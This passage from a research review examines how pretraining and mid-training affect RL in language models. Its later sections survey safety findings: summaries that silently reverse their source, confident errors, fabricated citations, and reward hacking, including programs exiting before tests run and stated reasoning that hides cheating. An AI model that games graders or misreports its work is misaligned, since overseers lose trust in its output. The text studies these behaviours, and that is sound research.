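| Runwal and colleagues | Bases from 3B to 24B | Base, mid-training mix, RL mix | About 27 billion mid-training tokens |
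| Bansal and colleagues | 1B and 4B | Checkpoint, model size, added mathematics data, SFT before RL | Training recipe, RL algorithm and rewards |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100M | Difficulty of RL problems; share of a rare topic in pretraining | Model size and amount of pretraining |
| Shen and colleagues | 20M to 680M for the main comparison | Model size, pretraining tokens, RL compute | Source of games, SFT recipe, RL puzzles |

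### Olmo 3 RL-Zero

Ettinger and colleagues built RL-Zero as a testbed for others to compare RL algorithms and study how a base model's data affects RL. They ran RL directly on the 7B base model for mathematics, code, precise instruction following, general chat, and a mixture of these.

The mathematics questions came from four public collections, with only one kept from each group of similar questions. Dropping those that the base model solved in all eight attempts left about 13,300. Questions that overlapped with the tests or with the base model's pretraining and mid-training text were also removed.

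In the mathematics run, accuracy on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 rose steeply for a couple of hundred steps, then slowly. Pass@32 rose too, which Ettinger and colleagues take as a sign that RL pushed the model beyond its initial ability. Thirty-two attempts are too few to show that, because in many of the cases where Yue and colleagues found the base model overtaking the RL-trained one, it did so only with more than 32 attempts. The mixed run improved in every domain, but less than the single-domain runs did.

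The 7B model's scores before and after RL were close to those in *DAPO*, which trained a 32B Qwen base for about ten times as many steps. The RL recipe isn't necessarily more efficient, because mid-training had thoroughly prepared the 7B base. The published mid-training data includes reasoning traces from Gemini and QwQ models. It also includes exercises that the developers generated with GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to teach particular habits, citing Gandhi and colleagues' work on verification and backtracking. One exercise includes a mistake and the recovery from it.

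Olmo 3 RL-Zero had therefore learned reflection from other companies' models before RL began. Outsiders can see this and measure its effect, which they can't do with Qwen. Ettinger and colleagues ran the same RL on two early mid-trained versions of the base model. The version with too little reasoning data kept writing short answers and didn't learn to backtrack or check its work.

They also repeated the RL with random rewards, and scores stayed flat or fell on every test. They read this as evidence that they had removed the test problems from the training data. This evidence is weak, because the effect of random rewards also varied between OLMo 2 checkpoints on newly generated problems, where contamination was impossible. The search of the training text is better evidence. The random-reward control does show that, on this base model, the gains depend on rewarding the right answers.

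### Making Llama respond to RL

Wang and colleagues first trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with the same RL on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen's answers grew steadily longer and its scores rose. Llama typically began with an empty answer box and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores improved little, and on GSM8K they fell.

They then trained separate copies of Llama on 20 billion more tokens each, changing one component of the data at a time, and ran the RL again.

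| Mid-training data | Result after RL |
|---|---|
| FineMath-4plus, a set of mathematical web pages | Marginal gain, with the same repetition |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro, another such set | Large gain |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% questions and short solutions | No further gain |
| The same, with 1% instruction data added | Better after 200 steps, with steadier answer lengths |
| MegaMath-Web-Pro with 10% questions and long reasoning | Large further gain, then sudden drops |

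The copies trained on the two sets of web pages had similar scores before RL and diverged only during it. Similarly, when the researchers extended mid-training to 100 billion tokens, the checkpoints at 70 and 100 billion scored about the same before RL, but the later one did better afterwards. A base model's test scores can therefore fail to reflect much of what mid-training has done for RL.

In the full recipe, each Llama model was trained on about 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical web text, and then on 20 billion more that included long reasoning examples, short solutions, or both. At 3 billion parameters, the model given long reasoning examples alone had the lowest average on four main tests before RL, 23.5% compared with 25.5% and 27.3% for the other two. After RL, it did best of the three and performed on a par with Qwen2.5-3B.

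So Llama's weak response to RL was not a fixed property of its architecture or original pretraining. The experiment doesn't show what Qwen's pretraining contained that Llama's lacked, because the added training could have fixed the weakness without supplying what was originally missing. The long-reasoning version also drew 30% of its last 20 billion tokens from two collections of reasoning distilled from stronger models. These roughly 6 billion tokens may account for a good part of the result, and Wang and colleagues list a recipe without distilled data as future work.

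RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, tried mid-training without a stronger model as teacher. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. The model wrote up to 64 different correct solutions to each of about 7,100 school-level problems, following strategies such as working backwards, and a separate reward model helped to select them. They fine-tuned the model on these solutions and then ran RL. Compared with RL alone, pass@64 was modestly higher, by 5.7 points on AIME 2024 and 2.9 on MATH-500.

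The paper also gives a reason why variety might help. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 1 − ε. A single RL update then changes that probability by about

ηAε²

where η is the learning rate and A the advantage. If N tokens share the probability equally, the change for the sampled one is about

ηA × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N)

The first expression gives 0.0001ηA when ε = 0.01. The second gives 0.25ηA when two tokens are equally likely, which is 2,500 times as large. A reward at that point can therefore shift a model between two continuations it has learned, but it hardly changes a model that has learned only one.

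### Seven bases from four families

Runwal and colleagues tested whether mid-training also helps model families other than Llama. They mid-trained base models from the Granite, Llama, Mistral and Nemotron-H families, each on about 27 billion tokens of web text, mathematics, code, science and chat. Mid-training alone raised mathematics scores by 15 to 40 points and code scores by 5 to 12 points.

After RL, the mid-trained models averaged 29 to 42 over six reasoning tests, compared with less than 12 for the original bases. When the researchers ran RL directly on the bases, most still scored close to zero on AIME. The mid-trained models had trained on 27 billion more tokens, so this comparison doesn't show how best to use a fixed amount of compute.

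The choice of data mattered more in mid-training than in RL. Adding science data to the mid-training mix raised the overall average by 3 to 6 points, while changing the RL mix moved it by less than 2. With science data in the mid-training mix, scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 17 to 28 points during RL.

Some of that rise may come from learning to give a valid answer. GPQA-Diamond offers four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The 8B Granite base scored 22.6%, then 17.3% after mid-training on mathematics alone. A model that scores below chance is probably often failing to give a valid choice, and science examples could teach it to give one without teaching it much science.

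Runwal and colleagues also found that mid-training changed more than 90% of the weights, while RL changed about 5%, in the same pattern whether or not mid-training had come first. Rounding in 16-bit weights can hide small updates, so the 5% may be too low. The matching patterns suggest that RL's success depended more on the starting weights than on where RL changed them.

### Starting RL early in pretraining

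Bansal and colleagues pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved intermediate checkpoints. Starting from each one, they ran RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL. The checkpoints came from a single run, so they differ only in how far pretraining had progressed.

RL raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18% on a checkpoint with only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. For checkpoints at 10 billion tokens or later, direct RL did about as well as SFT followed by RL, even though it used no written solutions. The base model's score comes from a prompt with eight worked examples, the number that worked best, so a poor prompt is unlikely to explain the gain.

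The early result is less surprising given that about a fifth of the pretraining data was high-quality mathematics, so the model had probably read about 800 million tokens of it by the 4-billion-token mark. It is also less surprising because the main results leave out the runs in which RL failed to improve the model, which happened for some early checkpoints under some random seeds. The 18% therefore describes what RL can achieve when it works, not what one attempt would achieve on average.

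Direct RL was less effective on the harder MATH problems, so Bansal and colleagues tried pretraining a 4B model on the same 50 billion tokens and, separately, pretraining the 1B model with 10 billion extra tokens rich in mathematics and reasoning. The larger model scored higher both before and after RL, but its gain was no bigger. The extra data made the gain substantially larger. Because that data came from Olmo 3's mid-training mix, which contains reasoning traces, it is unclear whether the larger gain came from mathematical knowledge or from practice at long reasoning.

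The researchers also tracked pass@32 on GSM8K. When RL followed SFT, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell, much as studies of released models had reported at larger k. When RL started from the pretraining checkpoint, both rose. They concluded that SFT, not RL, narrows what a model explores. SFT also lowered scores on six tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them essentially unchanged.

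SFT on one solution per problem was worse than RL at pass@1, but SFT on about 23 solutions per problem beat RL at pass@8 and pass@32. The latter result fits RRV and colleagues' argument for varied solutions.

### Arithmetic problems with known difficulty

Zhang and colleagues generated all of their training data. Each problem describes a series of quantities, such as the numbers of animals in several zoos, with later quantities depending on earlier ones. A problem's difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations it requires. A program checks every step of the model's solution as well as the final answer, so a correct answer reached through wrong steps doesn't count.

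In one experiment, researchers pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

| Test problems | Base with 128 attempts | Effect of RL on pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–10 operations | Solves nearly all | No gain from any of the four ranges |
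| 11–14 operations | Solves some | Gains when RL uses 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 operations | Solves almost none | Gains when RL uses 11–14 operations |

The largest gain in pass@128 was 42%, apparently in percentage points. Within the pretraining range, RL raised pass@1 but not pass@128. Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extends a model's ability only when pretraining has left room for improvement and the RL problems lie at the "edge of competence", where the model usually but not always fails.

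GRPO can learn almost nothing from very hard problems. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of six answers contains a correct one about 0.6% of the time. Problems with 11 to 14 operations produce groups that mix right and wrong answers often enough for training to begin.

A second experiment varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting. Most pretraining problems used a familiar setting and had up to 20 operations, while the second setting appeared only in the simplest problems, with 2 operations. The researchers then ran RL on equal numbers of problems from both settings, at every difficulty. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model's skill did not transfer to it. At 1%, the model could solve even 20-operation problems in that setting after RL. RL could teach the model to combine simple steps into long solutions,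 but only if pretraining had included those steps in that setting.

Zhang and colleagues also compared mid-training and RL at equal compute, which the *PRISM* comparison did not do. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. Pass@1 on problems in that range was highest when 20% of the compute went to RL and the rest to mid-training. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using 80% for RL worked better. Combining the two stages beat RL alone by 10.8% on these harder problems, so mid-training's benefit doesn't come only from extra compute.

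### Chess, and a check in mathematics

Shen and colleagues pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on chess games from Lichess. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out several possible lines of play before choosing a move. For RL they used chess puzzles and rewarded a model only if every move in its solution was correct. They ran 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

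A model's pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts moves in new games, predicted its pass@1 after a given amount of RL. For the early part of RL, before scores level off, the researchers fitted

score = reference score + B × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore adds B to the score. Models with more pretraining started RL with higher scores and also had a larger B, which grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. This interaction between pretraining and RL was measured across a series of base models instead of two.

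The split of compute between pretraining and RL that gave the best pass@1 depended on the total budget. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly, so extra pretraining was often the better way to raise it.

Because each move is visible, the researchers could see what RL had changed. On easy puzzles, it mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen after SFT, but it also reinforced wrong moves. These gains and losses could offset each other in an average, which would explain why pass@16 hardly changed.

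To test this outside chess, Shen and colleagues ran RL on checkpoints of a 1B-parameter language model taken after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining on mathematical text. As in chess, checkpoints with more pretraining scored higher at the same RL compute and improved faster. This supports the link between pretraining and RL gains, but the evidence about rare moves still comes only from chess.

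### What the controlled results say about pass@k

Zhang and colleagues propose a way to reconcile the two sides of the pass@k dispute. Yue and colleagues tested competition mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, and found that RL added no new solutions at large k. ProRL's clearest gains were on puzzles, which are probably much rarer in pretraining data. This pattern fits the arithmetic experiment well, but it is hard to confirm on released models, because researchers without the pretraining data have to infer the base model's coverage from the same scores they want to explain.

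Lack of room for improvement also doesn't explain why some models lost problems they could once solve. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to SFT, and the flat pass@16 in chess, where RL always followed SFT, is consistent with that. But the mathematics models in Yue and colleagues' study went straight from base to RL, and their bases still caught up. Pretraining on questions and answers may have had the same narrowing effect as SFT. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at k = 32, so the 1B model may have fallen behind its base at k in the hundreds.

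Even a large rise in pass@128 does not necessarily mean that a model has learned a new kind of step. RL could instead have made the model more reliable at operations it could already perform, for example by raising its accuracy on each operation from 65% to 90%, assuming independent errors.

| Invented example | Pass@128, 10 operations | Pass@128, 20 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 65% per operation | 82% | 2% |
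| 90% per operation | about 100% | about 100% |

On the longer problems, the model goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, only because it makes fewer slips. The arithmetic experiment shows that whether pass@128 rises depends partly on the problems used for RL.

Training in separate stages may also contribute to the loss of variety. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, pretrained a 124-million-parameter model and taught it logic puzzles. One version went through pretraining, mid-training and RL in sequence, while the other kept training on mid-training data during RL. With the same total compute, the mixed version reached higher pass@1 and pass@16. If this holds for larger models, some of the loss of variety in released pairs may come from dropping the earlier data when RL begins.

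### From small models to large ones

The arithmetic models were pretrained only on arithmetic problems, and their answers during RL fit within about 2,000 tokens. R1-Zero's base was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens covering many subjects, and its answers during RL could run to 32,768 tokens or more. A small model may have to give up one skill to gain another, while a large model may have room for both. Long answers also give RL more chances to reward a habit such as checking.

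The 1% threshold is especially hard to apply to released base models. In the arithmetic experiment, 1% of pretraining was about 100 million tokens, while for DeepSeek-V3-Base it would be 148 billion. If the threshold is really a number of tokens, a large web corpus passes it for most school and university subjects, and RL should be able to build on nearly all of them. If it is a share of pretraining, few individual subjects pass. Zhang and colleagues used one model size and one amount of pretraining, so their results can't distinguish the two.

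The evidence on model size is also mixed. Bansal and colleagues found no larger gain from RL at 4 billion parameters than at 1 billion, while Tang and colleagues claim that much larger models benefit disproportionately. Each chess puzzle also has a single correct line of play, and the whole vocabulary is 81 tokens, so a model can find a rare good move by chance far more easily than a rare good idea in a proof.

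The benefit of training just before RL looks like the most transferable result, because it appears both in small controlled models and in real base models of up to 24 billion parameters. *OctoThinker* and *PRISM* both used reasoning data from the Open R1 project, so the benefit they found could come from imitating a stronger model. In the arithmetic study, a program rather than a stronger model generated the mid-training data. The benefit therefore doesn't require distillation, though distillation may account for much of it in the larger models.

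Olmo 3 could be used to test how reasoning traces in mid-training data affect later RL. A researcher could remove the traces from the published data, repeat mid-training from the preceding checkpoint, and run the same RL on both versions. For the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues report that a mid-training run of 100 billion tokens took about a day and a half on 512 GPUs, including evaluation. At their price of $2 per GPU hour, that is about $37,000 before the cost of RL. The same experiment on the 7B model would cost much less.

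## Safety-related behaviour before and after RL

Most comparisons of base models with their RL-trained versions test mathematics or code. Far fewer test safety-related behaviour, such as misreporting a document, confidently stating a falsehood or cheating on a task. One reason is that developers rarely release a model at every stage of post-training.

The Allen Institute has released its OLMo and Tulu 3 models after each training stage. It trained Tulu 3 from Meta's Llama-3.1 bases with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Three papers from 2026 included the 8B version of Tulu 3 among the models they tested. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues) tested whether models summarize documents accurately. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues) counted wrong answers that models gave with high confidence. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi) measured how often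 models invent citations.

| Measure for Tulu 3 8B | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in faithfulness to documents (points) | Not measured | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Confident errors on 22,267 questions | 63 | 258 | 621 | 852 |
| Answers that cite a source | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |

RLVR caused only some of the changes between the base and final models. It slightly narrowed the faithfulness gap, added 231 of the 789 extra confident errors and hardly affected how often the model cited sources. Someone who compared only the base and final models might attribute all of the changes to RL.

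### Summaries that reverse the source

Zahraei and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents. Both documents in a pair use the same template and present a claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one makes a claim the model should agree with and the other makes the opposite claim. The model summarizes each document, and a second language model judges whether the summary reports the claim as written. A summary still counts as faithful if the model adds a separate disclaimer. The gap in the table is

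share of faithful summaries (agreeable claims) − share of faithful summaries (opposite claims)

The worst failure is silent inversion, in which the summary reverses the document's claim without warning. If a document reported that seat belts don't save lives, the summary would state that the study found they do. On safety-related topics such as health misinformation and social bias, Tulu 3 70B silently inverted 6.2% of the opposing documents after SFT and 46.9% after DPO. The share of faithful summaries fell from 90.9% to 36.3%. The share of hedged summaries, which at least give the reader a hint, rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%.

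RLVR didn't undo the change. Across all topics, the 70B model's gap was 31.2 points after DPO and 31.4 after RLVR. This is unsurprising, because a reward for correct mathematical answers doesn't depend on how faithfully the model summarizes.

The 46.9% figure probably doesn't apply to everyday documents. When Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, they found only two silent inversions in 4,592 responses. The responses were still often unfaithful, but they mostly softened the claims instead of reversing them.

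### Confident errors at four stages

Huang and colleagues asked each model short factual questions and measured its confidence as the geometric mean of its answer's token probabilities. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if this mean was at least 0.95. Such errors are dangerous because a system that sends only low-confidence answers to a person for review will miss them.

Confident correct answers also rose, from 6.5% of all questions for the base model to 24.6% after RLVR. The final model gave about four times as many confident answers as the base, and 13% of them were wrong, up from 4%. Post-training therefore made the model more confident overall but its confidence less reliable. The RLVR stage alone added about 740 confident correct answers and 231 confident errors.

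*The Alignment Paradox* calls this sequence a "causal ladder", which is too strong because the paper compares checkpoints that another developer had already trained, and each stage differs from the previous one in both data and training method. The results show that confident errors increased during the RLVR stage, but not which part of that stage caused the increase.

Huang and colleagues tested the effect of DPO directly by training an already instruction-tuned Mistral-7B for ten passes over the same preference data. Confident errors rose only from 1,615 to 1,630 in the first pass, but reached 2,409 by the eighth. When they limited how strongly DPO could separate preferred from rejected responses, the count after eight passes was 1,559. Prolonged DPO can therefore cause confident errors, at least in this model. The study has no equivalent experiment with RL.

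The size of the increase from the base model is also uncertain. Different tables in the paper give 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for Llama-3.1-8B on what appear to be the same questions. The RLVR model's 852 errors are about 37, 22 or 14 times as many, depending on which count is right.

### Giving a base model a safety test

A base model may avoid a bad behaviour only because it doesn't attempt the task. Naboulsi gave models 900 questions about law, science and medicine, some about works that don't exist, and checked the citations in their answers against databases and the web. The base version of OLMo 2 13B cited a source in only 5.3% of its answers, so it had few chances to invent one, while the final version cited a source in 76.3%. On questions about real but little-known works, the estimated chance that an answer contained a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to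 56.7% at the last training stage. Most of the increase came between the base model and SFT. Naboulsi warns that the 4.8% partly reflects the base models' failure to follow the instruction.

When Naboulsi explicitly asked for at least two citations, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in the post-trained models but fell from 9.0% to 0.8% in the three original bases. A fourth base, Qwen2.5-72B, fabricated more when asked for citations. The post-trained models may have learned to invent sources because evaluators rewarded answers that looked well supported, or they may have been following the request for citations when they had none to give. Naboulsi considers both explanations possible and notes that deciding between them would require changing the reward during training.

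Answer format can also distort comparisons between two post-trained models. In another chain of checkpoints that Huang and colleagues tested, confident errors fell from 186 in a Mistral-7B base to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO. The number fell after SFT because the model had learned to answer in full sentences, and the less predictable wording lowered the average probability of each answer. SFT had not reduced the model's overconfidence, and with a confidence threshold of 0.80, the SFT model made more confident errors than the base.

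Using the same prompt for both models can mean running the chat model without its chat format, which may make it behave unusually. Huang and colleagues tested this on three models.

| Model | Base, with two worked examples | Instruct version, chat format | Instruct version, bare question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

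The paper concludes that changes to the weights explain most of the increase in confident errors, but its table doesn't support this for two of the three models. Removing the chat format eliminated 529 of Llama's 619 extra errors and about two-thirds of Qwen's. The paper also describes the prompts without the chat format as identical, but the base model received an instruction and two worked examples, while the instruct version received only the question.

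Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, compared models' concepts with people's and added "Answer:" to the end of each prompt for base models. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in mid-training so that their base models could take the test. Adding these questions works, but it gives the models practice that another developer's base model may lack.

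Zahraei and colleagues collected summaries from the final version of Olmo 3 7B and measured whether each earlier checkpoint favoured the faithful or the unfaithful ones, so the base model didn't have to write anything. On safety topics, the base model favoured faithful summaries more often than the final model did, and the preference weakened most at the DPO stage. This method doesn't depend on a model's ability to follow instructions, but a model that favours the faithful summary when given both may still write an unfaithful one.

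For tests that require open-ended answers, researchers could report separately how often each model attempted the task and how often its attempts were bad. Naboulsi's citation counts partly do this, and they show that much of the difference between the base and later models is in how many citations they give, whether or not the citations are real.

### Which stage deserves the credit

Intermediate checkpoints help to divide a change among SFT, DPO and RL, but they show only what each stage did to the model it received. For Tulu 3, the measured effect of RL is

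M(SFT, DPO, RL) − M(SFT, DPO)

where M is the score after the stages in brackets. RL might have had a different effect without DPO:

M(SFT, RL) − M(SFT)

Tulu 3 8B already cited a source in four-fifths of its answers after DPO, so RLVR had limited room to raise the figure. Applying RL directly to the SFT model might have produced much of the same increase.

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trains models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Researchers can compare the effect of GRPO with and without earlier DPO. Every path starts with SFT because the model must learn to answer with an option number before the later stages can work. The design therefore can't show the effect of applying RL directly to the base model.

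The last stage of post-training isn't always RL. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes applying SFT after RL for three of the six model sizes. *Coopshift* (2026) compares cooperation in the base, SFT and "aligned" versions of seven model families. The aligned version is a DPO checkpoint in at least four of these families, including Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, which also have public RL versions. The paper's findings about post-training are therefore mostly not about RL.

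Repeating a training stage with different data gives the best evidence about what causes a behaviour. Zahraei and colleagues ran Tulu 3's SFT and DPO on Llama-3.1-8B with and without the safety data. Removing the data from both stages reduced the overall faithfulness gap after DPO only from 21.8 to 20.2 points, although faithfulness on safety topics improved by 7.5 points. In a separate test, they rebuilt the preference pairs to prefer faithful summaries of opposing documents and reran DPO, which reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

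This suggests that the preferences in the data matter a great deal, and that the DPO algorithm may not be the cause. RL with a reward based on the same preferences might produce the same failure. Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of the data and the algorithm without training models with several algorithms on identical data.

### Pretraining on text about AI

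Some safety-related behaviour may start before any of these stages. Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each, including mid-training, and varied what the text contained about AI. One model received ordinary data, and another received data with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, in which AI systems behaved badly (for one model) or well (for the other) in high-stakes situations.

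The researchers tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, a model designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and the researchers wrote none for the other 1,503.

| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, other scenarios |
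|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so scores of 45% and 51% don't show a preference for misaligned behaviour. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence that pretraining text affects these choices. The effect also appeared in scenarios that the documents didn't cover, although Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

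Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same SFT and DPO. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one pretrained on text about well-behaved AI. The advantage from pretraining therefore persisted after post-training. But the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, despite looking worse before post-training. This is another reason not to judge a finished model by its base.

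None of this post-training used RL, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage would survive a long RL run. RL trains on the model's own answers, so if the base model rarely tries to cheat, there might be little cheating to reinforce. But over a long run, the model might eventually find a way to cheat that RL then reinforces, regardless of what the base model had read about AI.

Tice and colleagues have released their models, so outsiders could test this by running the same RL on two of the bases, using tasks with known loopholes. This wouldn't require new pretraining, which took about 20,000 H100 hours per model. For other bases, adding the documents only in mid-training, the last tenth of the training data, gave most of the benefit.

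### Reward hacking and wider misalignment

A model reward hacks when it earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In a programming task, it might make the program exit before the tests run. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that models that learned such tricks in its production coding environments also behaved badly on unrelated tests, including tests for sabotage. Outsiders do not have those models' weights or environments, so they have tried to reproduce the result with open models.

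These replications have produced reward hacking more reliably than wider misalignment. In experiments with Olmo 3, researchers trained the 7B and 32B base models on synthetic documents about ways to cheat, then gave them a short round of SFT, followed by RL on coding problems with the same loopholes. Both models learned to cheat, but wider misalignment varied between runs and appeared mostly on one of the tests. The 32B model had already become more misaligned after training on the documents, before RL began, so comparing its base with its final version would overstate RL's effect.

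RL without such documents also taught gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, to reward-hack. They sometimes cheated on new kinds of task but showed almost no wider misalignment. Both had already been through their developers' post-training, which may have kept the cheating from spreading to other behaviour. Testing that explanation would require their base models, and the one for gpt-oss-120b is not public.

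*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, another post-trained model, and ran GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The researchers first trained some models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this didn't protect the models from becoming misaligned through hacking. As a control, they used the same environment with every loophole closed, which separates the effect of learning to hack from the effect of RL on code in general. They also repeated each condition four or five times, which matters because results vary so much between runs.

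The starting model seems to matter here, as it does in mathematics. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* fine-tuned Qwen and gpt-oss models on examples of exploits, then tested them on different exploits. The Qwen models hacked more only when explicitly asked to, while the gpt-oss models hacked more whether or not they were asked. The experiment used fine-tuning rather than RL, and many differences in the two families' earlier training could explain the result.

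Most of this work uses programming tasks, because a program can check whether the model exploited a loophole. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is a testbed in which models can edit both their solution and its tests. The paper warns that its results may not extend to other kinds of hacking and don't address deliberate deception. *K2-Horizon* similarly audits a released model's successful coding runs for signs of cheating.

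Changes in the honesty of a model's stated reasoning are harder to track. In some Olmo 3 runs, the model described an honest attempt at the problem in its reasoning, then cheated in its answer. This happened more often with a stronger KL penalty, but the comparison covers too few runs to establish a cause. Researchers also can't easily measure this mismatch before RL, because the models almost never cheated then.

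There is even less evidence on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. No published study appears to have compared it in a base model and its RL-trained version. A fair comparison would be difficult because many safety tests address the model as an AI assistant, and a base model may not adopt that role without a special prompt. That prompt could make the situation look more like a test.

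## What labs would need to release for credible outside study

OpenAI presumably still has the base model behind gpt-oss, and Alibaba presumably still has the pretraining data behind Qwen. Outsiders could answer many of the remaining questions about RL with files like these, but which files they would need depends on the question.

### Nine releases and the questions they answer

| Release | Question it makes answerable |
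|---|---|
| Exact starting checkpoint | How did the model behave immediately before RL? |
| Pretraining and mid-training checkpoints | When did a behaviour, or the ability to learn it through RL, first appear? |
| Searchable pretraining data, or a contamination lookup | Had the model seen the test problems? |
| RL prompts, environments and graders | What did the model practise, and what earned reward? |
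| RL code and settings | Would another reward or algorithm have given another result? |
| Checkpoints and rollout logs from the RL run | When did a behaviour change, and did it earn reward at the time? |
| SFT-only and RL-only branches | Would SFT on the same problems have had the same effect? |
| Repeated runs with new seeds | Does the recipe produce the change reliably, or did one run get lucky? |
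| Small siblings trained the same way | Does the result hold at other sizes, and can a university repeat it? |

Outsiders can use a starting checkpoint only if the lab identifies it. *Coopshift* compared the base and SFT versions of SmolLM2, a small open model. According to its release documentation, the SFT version was trained from a checkpoint with an 8k-token context, but *Coopshift* used the published 1.7B model as the base. The measured effect of SFT may include other differences between that checkpoint and the published base.

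Model names can mislead too, because a developer can replace the files behind a name. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), which uses OLMo, Tulu and Zephyr models from several training stages, records a snapshot hash for each download, a code that identifies one exact version of the files. Developers could easily include the parent model's hash on every model card.

Checkpoints from pretraining let researchers look for the point at which a model becomes able to benefit from RL. Mao and colleagues scanned 25 checkpoints from OLMo 2's main pretraining and 12 from its mid-training. Few model families allow this. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families because they offer fairly large models with closely spaced checkpoints. It includes no Qwen or DeepSeek models, although most RL research starts from Qwen.

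If a developer releases its pretraining data, researchers can search it for test problems, paraphrases of them, or any other text that might explain a result. The developer could instead offer a more limited lookup, storing fingerprints of short passages rather than their text and letting outsiders check whether a given string has a match. A lookup can confirm that the data included a test problem, but it can miss a translated or reworded copy.

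Researchers often need more than the list of training questions to study RL. Those who study reward hacking also need the environment and the grader, because the loopholes are in one or the other. The environment is the software in which the model acts, such as a folder of code with tests to run, and the grader is the program or model that sets the reward. With the training code, researchers could check other details, such as whether DeepSeek applied GRPO's division by length when training R1-Zero.

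Rollout logs would show what the model wrote during training and what reward each answer received. Suppose a model writes 16 answers to one question. Four of the six answers containing "wait" are correct, as are two of the other ten. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, GRPO gives the answers with "wait" an average advantage of +0.60 and the others −0.36. Training on this question therefore favours answers with "wait". Researchers could repeat this calculation over a whole run to find out whether a habit spread while answers containing it were being rewarded more than the others. The log wouldn't show that the word itself helped, since the model may write it more often in answers that are correct for other reasons.

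Training separate branches from the same checkpoint can show whether a change required RL. If a model checks its work more often after RL on 10,000 problems, SFT on correct solutions to those problems might have had the same effect. The developer can test this by training a second copy of the starting checkpoint with SFT alone. MiMo comes close to this comparison, but its SFT and RL branches used different data.

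Smaller models from the same family are useful because few outsiders can afford RL on a large model, but the smaller models have to share the large model's RL recipe as well as its pretraining. Four of the models in *K2-Horizon* share a 22-trillion-token pretraining corpus and recipe, and two pairs of them were trained on identical batches of data. But the developers adapted post-training to each size, for instance by adding a stage of preference training to the 3.7B and 7B models to stop repetitive loops. Outsiders can compare pretraining across these sizes directly, but a comparison of the finished models mixes the effect of size with that of the post-training recipe.

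### A minimum package for each question

The following packages are a proposal reasoned from the experiments described so far, not a published standard.

| Question | Minimum package |
|---|---|
| What did RL change? | The checkpoints immediately before and after RL; the RL prompts; the prompt format and token limit for each test. For a claim about the recipe: at least three runs |
| When did it change? | All of the above; RL checkpoints at regular intervals and at every change of settings; rollout logs with rewards |
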